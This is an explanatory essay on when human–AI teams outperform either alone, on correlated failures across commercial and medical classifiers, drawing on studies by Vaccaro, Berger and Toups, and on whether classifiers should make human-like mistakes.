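*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged well beyond images. The paper compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

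The outcome depended heavily on which of them was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single series of experiments illustrate this:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
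| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the people and the AI made independent mistakes on the bird photographs, both would have been wrong on about 5% of them, so the team's 10% error was about two-thirds of the way from the people's 19% to the best possible 5%. On the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI too often when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

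This is strong evidence against assuming that adding a person will improve a classifier that is more accurate than the person. It applies less directly to an operator who cares about rare, serious mistakes, because the experiments mostly compared average performance. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches fatal mistakes could still reduce the expected harm.

People may also have had little chance to learn in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback in any condition. The average effect was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, but neither is clearly different from zero. Among studies that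 explained the AI's answers, the gap was wider (−0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it).

None of the studies compared people who got feedback with people who did not, so something else about the experiments could explain the difference. Radiologists may also have learned during the MASAI trial. In an interim report on the first 80,000 women, screening with AI support found 20% more cancers than screening without it, and in the full trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the program and saw the results of recalled women's further tests, though a rise of this size could also be chance. Feedback on missed cancers is much slower, because a missed cancer can take two years to appear.

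### The same mistake at many sites

A second copy of the same model is useless as a second reader because both copies give the same answer to the same image. Models from different companies are not fully independent either. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied outcomes for people who could turn to any of several systems. They call it a *systemic failure* when every system gets a person's case wrong.

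Their image data came from three commercial services, sold by Google, Microsoft and Face++, that label the emotion on a face. The table shows how often all three failed on the same picture in each of four collections. The expected figures are the three error rates multiplied together, which assumes that the services make mistakes independently.

| Collection | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
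|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AFNET | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| EXPW | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

Shared failures were four to six times as common as they would be if the services' errors were independent. Some of the excess must come from pictures that are hard for everyone, and some may come from wrong labels, since all three services would be marked wrong for giving the right answer. But ten people labeled each picture in FER+, and the services also failed together on some pictures where nearly all ten agreed on the expression. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared training data or similar designs were responsible, because the companies reveal so little about their systems.

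Progress did not remove these failures quickly. Toups and colleagues followed the services, along with others that process speech and text, from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, cases that both competitors had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. A similar pattern appears in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The newer version of a commercial program gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% before. The update brought no measurable improvement for the patients who most needed a second reader, although some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

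The medical part of Toups and colleagues' study used 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. Two well-known models tended to fail on the same lesions, and the failures of two dermatologists overlapped even more. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often. The overlap between the dermatologists' failures showed no clear difference by skin tone. A patient with dark skin would therefore gain less from consulting the second model, and this disadvantage could not be seen from either model's accuracy alone.

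The two models failed together more often than chance on lesions that both dermatologists had got wrong, but not on lesions that both had classified correctly. This result comes from only two models, two dermatologists and a few hundred pictures, so it may not hold more widely, but it suggests that a second model would be most useful for catching mistakes that a doctor could also have caught.

A second opinion is less likely to catch an error when every hospital uses a copy of the same model. For example, an unusual form of a disease might affect one patient in 10,000. If 100 hospitals each examine 10,000 patients a year with one model that cannot recognise this form, about 100 patients a year get the wrong answer. The total would be the same if each hospital used a different model that failed on a different, equally rare form. But a patient who then sought a second opinion at another hospital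 would almost certainly get a correct answer, whereas with a shared model they would get the same wrong answer again. A single change, such as new scanner software, could also make every copy fail on the same day.

Using one model has an advantage once someone notices the problem, because one correction would fix every copy. Each hospital sees about one such patient a year, which looks like bad luck. Noticing the pattern depends on someone collecting the reports from all 100 hospitals, which would include about 100 similar cases. Toups and colleagues point out that individual organisations often cannot see one another's outcomes and have no reason to act alone, so they call on policymakers to monitor shared failures.

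### Should classifiers err as people do?

Steyvers and colleagues argue that good AI advice should be as independent of human judgement as possible. They recognise that this conflicts with the aim of building models that work as people do. Independence fits the view of Wolff and colleagues that a machine more accurate than people must use features people do not. On this view, a network trained to make the same mistakes as people loses its main advantage as a partner.

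The case for human-like mistakes is about trust. Prabhakar complained in 2016 that machines failed in ways no person would, rather than that they failed too often. Such failures leave users unable to guess when to be careful. People know roughly when other people will struggle, such as in fog or with a blurred photograph. If a classifier failed in the same conditions, its users could foresee many of its failures without studying the system first.

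The two sides are partly arguing about different properties, because a mistake can be foreseeable even if a person would not make it. A radiologist who knows that a program misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain can watch for those patients, although no colleague would make that mistake. Learning when to trust an AI requires a regular pattern in its mistakes. In case-by-case records from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better AI only when there were informative signals of when it was right.

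People may be unable to catch the mistakes they can foresee. If a classifier fails only on images that people also get wrong, the person checking it will usually approve the wrong answer. A checker can most easily correct mistakes on images that people classify correctly, which are unhuman mistakes in the first sense. Strange wrong answers are also easier to catch. A checker will immediately reject "baseball bat" for a picture of a toothbrush, but may accept "malamute" for a picture of a husky.

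A program used as a second reader in cancer screening is more useful if its mistakes are independent of the radiologist's, as long as the radiologist commits to an answer before seeing the program's and a competent person settles the disagreements. The program also has to be about as accurate as the radiologist. Making a classifier more human-like can reduce both its independence and its accuracy. Blurring the pictures for OpenCLIP, for example, raised its error consistency with people and lowered its accuracy.

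Being able to foresee a machine's mistakes matters more when a person supervises it without checking each answer. The operator of a partly automated car has a second or two to take over and cannot compare labels with the software. If the car had trouble in the same situations as human drivers, the operator would at least know when to pay closer attention, but the operator of the Tempe test car had no such cue.

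When nobody reviews a classifier's answers, as with software that sorts millions of photographs, there is no second reader, prone to different mistakes, to catch its errors and no supervisor to warn about them. The operator should then choose the system with the lowest expected harm, whether or not its mistakes resemble people's.

Vision scientists have a different reason to want human-like mistakes. They use networks as models of how people see, and a network that correctly recognises even the objects people get wrong is a poor model of human vision, however useful it might be in a hospital.
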